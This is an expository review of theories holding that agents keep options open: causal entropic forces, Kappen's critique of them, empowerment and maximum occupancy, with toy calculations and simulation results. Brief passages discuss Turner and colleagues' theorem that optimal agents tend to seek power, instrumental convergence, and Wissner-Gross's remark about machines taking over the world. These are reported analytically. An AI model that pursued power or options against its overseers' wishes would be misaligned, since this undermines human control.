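# Are intelligent agents driven to keep their options open indefinitely? Causal entropic forces, empowerment and related accounts

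## The question and the concepts it needs

Several theories in physics, biology and artificial intelligence are meant to explain intelligent behaviour without giving the agent a task. In this literature, an agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and an option is a future the agent could still reach. According to these theories, an agent will end up doing sensible things simply by keeping many options open. In rival accounts, agents often keep options open because doing so serves their goals or helps them stay alive.

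The standard demonstration uses a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. In control engineering, the task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart back and forth. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) did not give their simulated controller this task. At each step, it chose the push after which the next ten pushes could most affect the pole's angle. The pole stayed up, because a pole that has tipped too far falls whatever the controller does next, while different pushes from near the vertical lead to many different angles. Two later theories produced related results. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), a cart swung up a hanging pole and steadied it. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024), the pole kept swinging from side to side.

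Programmers wrote each simulation to move the cart in the direction that increases a particular quantity, without instructing it to balance anything. Whether that matters depends on what "driven" means.

### Three senses of "driven"

Wissner-Gross and Freer describe option-keeping roughly as a law of nature, which, like gravity, needs no program or motive in the things it acts on. They postulate a causal entropic force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures, and they offer it, with some hedging, as the basis of a "potentially universal" thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. A simulation cannot establish that, because it only shows what a cart would do if such a force acted on it. A real cart with nobody at the controls lets its pole hang. They also move away from physics a few sentences after the word "universal", when they suggest that agents might estimate the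 force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world, which would take a brain or a computer. *Comment* (2013), a reply from Radboud University in Nijmegen, disputes the mathematics as well, arguing that the force is zero when time runs in discrete steps and the noise is the same in every state.

A drive can also be an objective that evolution or a designer has put into the agent, as evolution did with hunger. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they don't reach this preference by working out how a corkscrew affects their chances of survival. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution, which cannot prepare an animal for every situation separately, has given organisms a general preference for being prepared. The weak form of this hypothesis is only that organisms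 without a specific goal behave *as if* they maximised their influence over what they will sense later. The strong form, which the paper does not propose for living things, is that organisms actually compute this influence. A designer can write the objective into a machine, so the remaining question is whether it is useful. Salge and colleagues concede that it is not useful when the state the designer wants offers few options.

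Alternatively, an agent may keep its options open because they help it get something else it wants. Money, for example, serves so many purposes that one can guess a stranger would like more of it without knowing the stranger's plans. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in many environments, most of the goals one could give an idealised agent make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued earlier that some intermediate aims serve a wide range of final goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

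Behaviour often fails to distinguish between these readings. An animal that avoids dead ends, for example, fits all of them. A better test is a situation where an agent can get what it wants only by closing off other futures. An agent with a built-in preference for options should hesitate or refuse, while one that keeps options open as a means to its goals should accept the loss.

### Two senses of "indefinitely"

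"Indefinitely" can describe how far ahead the agent looks or how long it keeps its options open. An agent can easily do one without the other. A couple who save for thirty years to buy a house look far ahead, but then spend all their savings. A shopkeeper who checks every evening that the till holds enough change for the morning looks only one day ahead, but may never run out.

The balancing cart resembles the shopkeeper. Its controller looks only eleven steps ahead, and Klyubin and colleagues stress that it has no "overarching plan" to balance the pole. The pole stays up because the same short calculation succeeds at every step. The agents that Turner and colleagues study can resemble the couple. When such an agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, it tends to move towards places from which it can still reach many final states, and then it settles in the one that its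 goal favours. The agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe also take the whole future into account, with later steps counting for less, but they search for resources so that movement "never ends".

So a theory can be right in one sense and wrong in another. The balancing cart is decent evidence that short foresight can keep options from running out, at least when balancing a pole, but it is poor evidence for unlimited foresight. If Turner and colleagues are right, far-sighted agents have reason to keep their options open, since doing so helps with most goals, but no reason to keep them open forever. Both results could hold even if the claim about a law of nature is false, because a designer can give a machine an objective whether or not physics contains a matching force.

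### A corridor with a drain at one end

The theories differ a good deal in what they count, and a toy world shows how much that matters. A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a wall beyond A and a drain, D, beyond C. The robot's state is the place it occupies, and its actions are left and right. Moving left from A bumps it against the wall, and moving right from C drops it into D. D is an absorbing state, one that no action leads out of, and modellers use such states to represent death.

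A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as tossing a coin to choose between two actions. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Textbook versions add a reward, a number that the agent collects as it acts. Turner and colleagues do not specify a reward, because they want to find what holds for most possible rewards. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replace the reward with entropy.

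A path is a sequence of states, or of actions and states, that could follow from the present. The horizon is how far into the future the paths extend. From B, with a horizon of two steps, the robot has four paths: B-A-A, B-A-B, B-C-B and B-C-D.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the outcomes, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten only 0.47 bits. With N equally likely outcomes, the formula reduces to log N. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each step, its four paths from B are equally likely, so the path entropy is 2 bits. From C, the robot drops straight into the drain half the time, so it follows C-D-D with probability ½, and C-B-A and C-B-C with probability ¼ each, which gives 1.5 bits. From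 D, the path entropy is zero. A force towards higher path entropy would therefore push the robot from C back to B, even though the calculation has no term for danger.

Entropy alone does not measure how much control an agent has over its future. Suppose that the robot's wheels slip one time in ten and carry it the wrong way. If it chooses its direction at B by tossing a coin, it lands on A or C with equal probability, which is 1 bit of entropy. Knowing which way it tried to go leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the action X and the next state Y, written I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). It measures how much knowing X tells one about Y. If the wheels slipped half the time, the entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero because the robot's choice would have no influence on where it landed.

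Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve. A robot that always goes left conveys no information through its choices, but if it slips one time in ten, the capacity is still 0.53 bits, because capacity depends on what the robot could do. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. Salge and colleagues show that when actions never slip, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

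Counting this way can change whether the robot backs away from the drain, depending on how far ahead one counts. After exactly two steps without slips, the robot can be in A, B or D if it started from B, and in A, C or D if it started from C. Both starting points allow three end states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so two-step empowerment gives the robot no reason to leave C. After three steps, it can be in any of the four places if it started from B (2 bits), but only in A, B or D if it started from C (still 1.58 bits), so B is better.

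An alternative to a fixed cut-off is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. If the robot gets one point for every step outside the drain, for ever, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The first 22 steps contribute about 90 per cent of the total at γ = 0.9, but only about 20 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that sums rewards over an infinite future can therefore still be quite short-sighted in practice, and how far ahead it effectively looks depends on γ.

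### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than these calculations. In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as the system it regulates has in its behaviour. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, tied the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove. The regulator uses its variety to hold something steady, and may need only a little of it. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment although it can only raise or lower its rate of random movement. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster (1973) ended a lecture on perception, *On Constructing a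 Reality*, with an ethical rule: "act always so as to increase the number of choices". This is a rule for how people should act, not a claim about what drives them, and *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), a tribute to him, takes "choices" to mean workable alternatives rather than options of any kind. The entropic force comes from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules can be arranged in more ways when crumpled than when straight, and Wissner-Gross and Freer applied this idea to future paths instead of present arrangements. Klyubin and colleagues point to a simpler related idea in the board game Othello, where the number of moves open to a player is a powerful guide to good play.

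### The five positions

In the theory of causal entropic forces, a physical force pushes systems towards states with higher path entropy, calculated over paths up to a time horizon τ. In the empowerment account, agents prefer states from which their actions can make the most difference to what they will sense n steps later. According to the maximum occupancy principle, agents act to maximise the discounted entropy of their future actions and states, and they eat and avoid death in order to keep moving. Those who treat options as means hold that an agent keeps them because they serve its goals. Turner and colleagues measure this benefit with POWER, an agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals from a given state. Those who put survival first hold that self-maintenance, action that keeps the agent existing and functioning, comes before any interest in options. One formal relative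 of this view is active inference, the theory that agents act to keep their observations close to those expected of the kind of system they are. The boundaries between these accounts are open to argument. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) treats empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference as variations on a single scheme, in which agents maximise entropy under constraints.

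## Causal entropic forces: option-keeping as a law of physics

Wissner-Gross and Freer start from the entropic force that makes a stretched rubber band pull back. A simple model is a chain of four links, each pointing left or right. If the right-hand end is four links from the left-hand end, every link must point right, so only one arrangement is possible. If it is two links away, there are four arrangements, and if the ends are together, there are six. Heat keeps jostling the links, which tends to shorten a straightened chain, so someone holding its ends feels a pull. The force is F = T ∇S, where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of the arrangements that fit a given distance between the ends, and ∇S is the rate at which that entropy changes with the distance.

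Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the formula but count the paths that a system could take between now and a horizon τ, grouping together all the paths that start from the same present state. The causal path entropy of that state is

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

This is the familiar −Σ p log p, with an integral over continuous paths in place of a sum. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) from its present state x(0), averaged over everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. The constant k_B, Boltzmann's constant, converts the result into the units that physicists use for entropy. The force is then

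F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), taken at the present state X₀.

T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strongly the force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures. T_c and τ are the only free parameters.

### A corridor of five cells

A corridor of five cells with a wall at each end shows what the force does. At each step, a walker may stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. A walker in an end cell has five possible two-step paths. If it stays first, it has two options for the second step, and if it moves inwards first, it has three. Counting the paths from each cell in the same way gives 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 along the corridor.

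If all the paths from a cell are equally likely, the path entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths: 2.32 bits at the ends, 3 bits next to them and 3.17 bits in the centre. The force pushes the walker towards the centre. It is about four times as strong between an end cell and its neighbour as between that neighbour and the centre, so the wall affects the walker mostly when it is close.

Equal likelihood is an assumption. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, makes this assumption because it gives the highest entropy, and treats the whole principle as a claim about what we know of a system's future path. If the walker instead picks at random among the moves open to it at each step, the figures become 2.29, 2.97 and 3.17 bits, and the centre still has the highest.

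The horizon matters more. After one step the path counts are 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, so the centre has no advantage over the cells next to it. With longer horizons, the walls also reduce the counts for cells further away, and the centre comes out ahead. Its advantage over an end cell levels off at twice as many paths.

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes. The first is a world that looks the same from every position. For example, if we bend a corridor of five cells into a ring, every cell has nine two-step paths, so no cell is better than another. The force also vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero, because no future is left to vary. Finally, it vanishes if both the system and its surroundings are deterministic. Each state then has exactly one future, with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the path entropy is zero everywhere.

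This last case is odd for a theory about options. A chess player has plenty of options even though her pieces always go where she moves them. Her options come from the moves she could choose, whereas the variety in a causal path entropy comes from randomness in the world. Unlike causal path entropy, empowerment does not vanish when actions have fully predictable effects.

### Random kicks and long futures

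To simulate the force, Wissner-Gross and Freer need a source of randomness. They connect the parts of the system that they want to push to a heat reservoir at temperature T_r. At short, regular intervals, friction cancels the old momentum of those parts and the reservoir gives them a random kick, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Between kicks, everything moves predictably. From these assumptions they derive a more practical formula:

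F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

Here f_j(0) is the random kick that begins a given path. To evaluate the formula, one multiplies each first kick by −Pr ln Pr, the amount that its path contributes to the variety of possible futures, and adds up the results over many paths. If kicks to the left open up more varied futures than kicks to the right, the total points left, and the force pushes the system that way.

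The variety of futures depends on everything that moves in the system, including parts the causal entropic force does not act on directly. This is why, in the simulations, the force can lead a disc to move other objects.

### Four simulations

The simplest simulation puts a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force drives it to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this with ordinary diffusion, in which the particle's average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would remain its starting point.

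In the cart-and-pole simulation, Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force only to the cart, and the pole ended up balanced upright. They explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little further effort. A spinning pole would also pass through every angle, but it would keep turning in one direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momentum. They add that the upright pole wobbled much as a standing person sways, but they did not fit the simulation to data.

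The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stands for an animal, and a small disc is stuck inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. Another small disc, the potential tool, lies outside. Under the force, the large disc knocked the tool into the tube, where it hit the stuck disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc about, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call "a sort of 'play'".

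In the cooperation puzzle, two large discs sit in separate compartments. Each can push down on a small handle, and a string connects the two handles by way of a bar that holds a target disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together moves the target far more effectively than pulling alone. They also started the large discs at different heights, so that they would have to coordinate their timing. The discs lined up, pushed down in tandem and brought the target within reach.

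The definition of path entropy accounts for a good deal of these results, striking as they are for a formula with two parameters. Freeing a stuck disc adds new paths to the system, so the force pushes the system towards freeing it whether or not the large disc can use it. The cooperating discs receive separate pushes, but both pushes depend on the variety of futures of the whole system, so the discs in effect share an objective from the start. The lack of a shared objective is a large part of what makes cooperation hard for real animals. The results also depend on which objects the modeller includes in the system, and so on what counts as a different future.

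In all four simulations, interesting behaviour appeared only under two conditions. The horizon τ had to be longer than the natural timescale of the system, which for the cart and pole is the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. The energy k_B T_c also had to be larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. For a pole that weighs 100 grams and is half a metre long, that is about half a joule, which would put T_c above 10²² kelvin. The centre of the sun is at roughly 10⁷ kelvin. The T in the formula for the chain is a temperature that a thermometer can measure in a rubber band, but T_c is a parameter that sets the strength of the force. The modeller has to raise it until the force can overcome gravity.

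### Kappen's objection

The reply from Radboud University, Hilbert Kappen's *Comment*, needs only two facts about entropy to reach its conclusion that the force is zero.

If each step of a path depends only on the state just before it, the entropy of the path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The entropy of a bell curve depends on its width, not its centre. In one dimension it is ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½, where σ² is the variance. Gravity, springs and the system's own speed shift the centre of the bell curve for the next step, but they don't change its width. So if the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system is. The total is then the same for every starting point, whether a pole hangs down or stands upright, so its slope is zero and there is no force.

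The formula with the random kicks leads to the same conclusion. A first kick to the left is as likely as an equal kick to the right, and the later kicks have the same odds after either, so the two get equal weight and cancel.

The walls in the corridor did reduce the number of paths, but only because the walker had fewer moves at the ends, which made the randomness weaker there. Suppose that in every cell the walker gets a push to the left, a push to the right or no push, each with probability ⅓. In an end cell, the outward push sends it against the wall and back into the same cell, now moving inwards. If the record of the path includes the direction of motion, this differs from standing still. Every cell then has three distinct outcomes per step and nine equally likely two-step paths, so the path entropy is 3.17 bits throughout. Kappen makes the same point about elastic walls in general: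 bouncing removes no paths, because each path that bounces is a mirror image of one that would have carried on.

The table gives the two-step path entropy, in bits, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | End cells | Cells next to the ends | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available paths equally likely | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Same pushes everywhere, walls reflect, direction recorded | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
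| Same pushes everywhere, walls reflect, direction not recorded | 2.06 | 2.95 | 3.17 |
| Same pushes everywhere, walls remove the walker, lost paths dropped | 1.76 | 2.82 | 3.17 |

As the bottom row shows, walls that absorb the walker restore the force. Of the nine possible two-step paths from each position, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 survive. These are the original counts, but near the walls the probabilities of the surviving paths sum to less than one. Kappen accepts that absorbing walls could produce a force, but says the behaviour would then come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls. He also notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions in all their examples as elastic.

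Wissner-Gross and Freer complicate this by stating in their derivation that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero. If they mean that walls turn every path back, the total probability stays at 1 and Kappen's result applies. If they mean that such paths are discarded, there is a force, but their derivation has a gap. The slope of the entropy includes a term for how the total probability changes with the starting point, and they use the same statement to justify omitting that term. Omitting it is valid only if the total doesn't change, but discarding paths near a wall changes it.

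Hiding a variable can also restore the force. If nobody records the walker's direction, a walker that has bounced off the wall looks the same as one that stood still, so the outcomes in the end cells become less varied. Kappen allows that something like this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but he doesn't think it explains the box or the cart and pole, and he notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention that anything must be hidden. The corridor suggests that leaving out momentum could produce a force in the box too, but Wissner-Gross and Freer define paths by position and momentum together, so momentum isn't hidden in their equations. A program that estimates probabilities from a limited sample of paths might still blur such details, which could explain why the simulated objects moved at all, but this is a guess.

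Path entropy also has no finite limit as the time steps shrink toward continuous time. The usual remedy is relative entropy, which measures how far the distribution of paths under the actual dynamics departs from the distribution under some reference dynamics with the same noise. Relative entropy does vary with the starting point, so it could supply a force. In control theory, it measures the average control effort needed to steer a system away from its reference motion. But it requires a choice of reference dynamics, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

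In Kappen's equations, if the noise varies from place to place, doubling the width of the distribution of random kicks adds one bit of entropy per step. A causal entropic force would therefore also tend to push a particle towards the places where the noise is strongest. A sailor who followed this rule would steer into storms, where the boat's future is least predictable, and few people would call that keeping options open.

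Kappen's comment seems right about the equations. It leaves open what quantity Wissner-Gross and Freer's program was increasing, but it does not prove that the simulations ran differently from how they describe them. They do not seem to have published a reply, and there seems to be no independent replication of the four simulations. A GitHub user called dyth has tried to rebuild the particle in a box from their description, but reports that the code can't reproduce the experiment reliably and that the particle tends to move in the wrong direction. The user blames an error in the code, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result.

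### Is it a real force?

Even if the mathematics worked, one could doubt that the force exists. Wissner-Gross and Freer write that it "can be treated as a real microscopic force", one that acts directly on the parts of a system. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that this physics is made up, because real particles don't obviously behave this way. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), the science writer Philip Ball agrees that the rule is invented but thinks physicists are entitled to invent rules. They often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different law, especially in cosmology and string theory, and the answers help them learn which features of a phenomenon are essential. He adds that this rule resembles ideas that physicists already take seriously. In quantum electrodynamics, they calculate a photon's trajectory by a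 kind of sum over all its possible paths, and some have proposed that systems far from equilibrium maximise their entropy production from moment to moment.

Ball's defence of the simulations as a "what if" justifies publishing the paper, but it means giving up the idea that the force is a law of nature. The simulations then bear on real animals only if something in an animal has the same effect as the force. The chain's pull comes from molecules that can be observed jostling now, and possible futures can't push on anything in this way. If an agent estimates the force by sampling possible futures, the "force" would simply be a decision rule.

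According to Ball, Davis attributed part of the disagreement to their professions. Physicists may admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers care little about brevity and want theories that explain or compute more than existing ones.

Canessa (2013) also disputes the paper's priority. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, he compares its equations with those of his 2004 model, in which moving particles form an elastic body, and argues that the main relations had already appeared there. The formulas do look alike, but Canessa's sums run over the states of the body and contain no time horizon, so they describe the same kind of entropic force as the stretched chain. They don't support the disputed step from present states to future paths.

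### An equation for intelligence

In the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer hedge their claim about adaptive behaviour and call their work a first step towards relating intelligence to entropy.

Wissner-Gross made much stronger claims in public. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), which appeared the day the paper was published, he calls the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In a TEDx talk that November, *A new equation for intelligence* (2013, also circulated as *An equation for intelligence*), he says he believes there is a single equation for intelligence. He says that intelligence *is* a force that acts to maximise future freedom of action, and that F = T ∇S_τ is probably the closest thing to an E = mc² for intelligence that he has seen.

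Most of the evidence in the talk comes from a video about Entropica, the software behind the simulations. Besides balancing a pole and solving the animal puzzles, Entropica plays the video game Pong against itself, keeps a social network connected while friends drift apart, sends a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal and makes money by trading shares. According to the narrator, it does all this without being told to. Ball, who had seen an Entropica video in May, found it "rather over the top" and wondered whether the software had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple simulation. The narrator of the talk's video says that the share was simulated and that its price moved up and down within a range, so buying low and selling high was bound to make money.

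Wissner-Gross also suggests that the urge to control all possible futures comes first and that intelligence may emerge from it, which reverses the usual story of machines that become intelligent and then try to take over the world. He explains goals, too, as a way to gain options later. He compares trying to win a game of chess to going through a tunnel to reach the many places on the other side, or to tying up money in an investment to have more of it later. This is a reasonable account of some goals, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because with a long enough horizon one can describe almost any sacrifice as an investment in later options. A test would have to fix the horizon and the list of possible futures before looking at the behaviour, and he does not do this in the talk.

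Other scientists were more cautious. In Inside Science, Simon DeDeo, who studies biological and social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, called the paper an honest attempt to wrestle with big questions, but also "not science as usual". The computer scientist Jeff Clune wanted to understand the mechanism better and had some reservations, which he thought might stem from differences in jargon.

### Groups of agents, with and without foresight

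Later work has mostly treated causal path entropy as something that agents compute. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) simulates agents that build internal maps of what could happen around them. Patterns form across the group, and their onset depends on how far the agents' maps overlap in space. Hornischer and colleagues present this as a universal physical mechanism. But the mechanism describes what happens when many agents that already have foresight share a space, and it does not require a force that acts on things without foresight.

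*Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) studies agents that do not plan ahead. They wander at random on a square grid, moving only into empty neighbouring squares, and stay still while touching at least two other agents. Even so, they gather into long, branching chains. A connected cluster stretches from one side of the grid to the other once these agents fill about 46 per cent of the squares, compared with about 59 per cent for agents scattered at random and left in place.

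Andrecut attributes the clustering to an ordinary attractive entropic force, which arises from the agents' current arrangement. As evidence, he shows that a measure of the variety of neighbourhoods around empty squares peaks at the same density, 46 per cent. The stopping rule may be a simpler explanation. An agent that wanders at random and halts wherever it touches two others will eventually stick to a cluster, even if nothing pulls it there. On either explanation, complicated collective order can arise without foresight, so finding it in a flock or a crowd is not evidence that the members are maximising their future paths. In Andrecut's simulations, the agents end up with hardly any future paths, because they all eventually join a cluster and stop moving.

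## Empowerment: option-keeping as control over the future

A sailor in a storm has many possible futures but little control over which one happens. Causal path entropy is therefore high, but empowerment is low, because empowerment measures only the differences that the sailor's actions can make and that the sailor can later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and a companion paper, then developed it in *Keep Your Options Open*, the 2008 paper with the balancing cart. They were looking for something that evolution could have built into an animal.

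### A stand-in for fitness

Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback, because the animal only dies or reproduces, often long after the choices that mattered. Klyubin and colleagues therefore suggest that organisms carry a simpler signal that they can evaluate immediately. Pain is one such signal. Salge and colleagues point out that an animal that touches fire pulls away because it hurts, without considering what burns do to its health. Empowerment would be a similar signal for how well placed the animal is to act.

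To do this job, the measure has to be local, so that an animal can compute it from how its own actions affect its sensors over the next few steps. It also has to work the same way for different bodies, because evolution keeps changing them. Klyubin and colleagues give the examples of money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. These have nothing physical in common, but the same formula could be used to explain why each is worth having.

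They applied the idea to bodies as well as behaviour. An animal wastes effort on a limb whose effects it can't sense, and on a sensor that detects nothing relevant to its actions, so evolution might favour bodies with higher empowerment. In one simulation, an agent moved about a grid that contained a source of a marker substance, and a program evolved the placement of the agent's sensors to maximise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. Near the source, the sensors clustered in a way that located it in two dimensions. Far away, they formed something like a compass, which gave only a direction. The program did not specify either arrangement in advance. But it was designed to maximise empowerment, so the result can't show that natural selection does the same. Salge and colleagues propose testing this by evolving agents for some other objective and seeing whether their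 empowerment rises anyway.

### The definition

Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent senses after the last of them. The world fixes p(s | a, r), the probability of sensing s if the agent carries out the sequence a from the state r. The n-step empowerment of that state is

E_n(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r).

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences. The probabilities p(s | a, r) must describe the effect of intervening to set the actions. A rooster that crows before every sunrise has no empowerment over the sun, because its crowing predicts the sunrise without causing it. Most work also assumes that the agent commits to the whole sequence in advance. This makes the calculation much easier but can understate the control of an agent that reacts to what it sees.

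In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting end states, as with the robot in the corridor. Each sequence leads to exactly one end state, so knowing A determines S, and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is largest when all the reachable end states are equally likely. The agent could always make them so by picking one sequence for each end state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. With N distinguishable end states, the maximum is log N.

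Empowerment counts only the outcomes an agent can distinguish. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows its starting coordinates, its four moves lead to four different, predictable readings, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, it can move just as well, but its later position doesn't show which way it moved, so its empowerment is zero.

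With noise, the possible outcomes of different action sequences overlap, so counting outcomes no longer works. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability, then measures how far each sequence's distribution of outcomes is from the average distribution across all sequences. It raises the probability of the sequences that differ most, lowers the rest, and repeats until the mutual information stops rising.

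One might wonder why anybody bothers with the maximum when it would be easier to assume that the agent chooses at random. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, answer with an agent that has 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, it reaches the second state only one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is

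−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats,

which Jung and colleagues give as about 0.05. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) On this measure, the agent has almost no choice. But it plainly has two options. The capacity comes from giving probability ½ to the odd action and sharing the other ½ among the remaining 99, which yields ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

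The difference can grow with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions in a world of three states, one of them a trap. From a state where the two actions have different effects, the agent has two effective choices after one step on either measure. After five steps, the capacity still gives 2, but uniform choice gives only 1.14, because most of the 32 action sequences end in the trap. The capacity is the right measure of what the agent could bring about, though the uniform-choice figure might matter more for an agent that chooses its actions poorly.

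### From a measure to behaviour

Empowerment assigns a number to each state but doesn't specify which action to take. Most studies add a greedy rule, under which the agent predicts where each available action leads, computes the n-step empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action that leads to the highest value. The agent doesn't draw its actions from the distribution that achieves the capacity. Doing so would maximize the information its later sensations carry about its actions, which it has no reason to do.

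An agent can value options that it never uses. In a static maze, an empowerment-seeking agent walks to the spot from which it could reach the most places, and then has no reason to leave. It can also get stuck on the way, because the greedy rule keeps it in place if all the neighbouring states have lower empowerment, even if a state with much higher empowerment lies a few steps further on.

### Mazes, boxes and a taxi

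Klyubin and colleagues began with a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could step in four directions or stand still, so it had 3,125 possible five-step sequences. It could reach 11 cells from the worst starting points and 46 from the best, which gives a five-step empowerment of 3.46 to 5.52 bits. On an open plain, it could reach 61 cells.

They also found that cells with higher empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to the other cells in the maze. An agent that looks only five steps ahead can therefore find a fairly central position, which is a good place to wait when the destination is still unknown. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty. The relation holds only in worlds that are similar throughout. Salge and colleagues note that it did not hold in a world with a pushable box when the box lay beyond the agent's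 horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always help. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny room may look as free as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting cell, so empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to act through limited mortals to find anything worth doing. Sensors can cause the same problem. If the agent could sense its entire past sequence of actions, every sequence would lead to a distinct reading from every starting point, and empowerment would again be the same everywhere. This complicates the question of indefinite foresight, because in a world where nothing is irreversible, an agent that looks far enough ahead no longer has a reason to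 prefer states that keep its options open.

Empowerment depends on both acting and sensing, as an open grid with a single box in the middle shows. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere. If the box can't be moved, it is just an obstacle, so empowerment is lower near it whether or not the agent can see it.

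Jung and colleagues found a similar effect in a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid can pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop the passenger at another. Each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. They computed three-step empowerment for all 500 states. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. A programmer would give the taxi these same places as subgoals. However, a good part of this result came from the way the simulation was designed. Picking up and dropping off were two of the taxi's six actions, and a successful delivery moved the taxi back to the centre and produced a new passenger. Jung and colleagues attribute the especially large rise at the destination to this reset.

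### Pendulums, a bicycle and a gymnast

The 2008 balancing cart used a coarse grid of states, and its controller was given the probability that each push would lead to each state. Jung and colleagues wanted a method for smoothly varying quantities such as angles and speeds. Their first test was a pendulum with a motor at its hinge. The motor could produce at most 5 newton-metres of torque, while gravity exerts almost twice that on the horizontal pole, so the motor couldn't lift it directly. The controller chose among five torques and used three-step empowerment, which meant comparing 125 sequences. It swung the pole back and forth to build up energy, brought it upright and held it there for the rest of the 20-second run. Its movements were close to those of an optimal controller that Jung and colleagues had given the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible.

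As with the balancing cart, the outcomes of different actions are further apart near the top, because gravity amplifies the effect of a small push.

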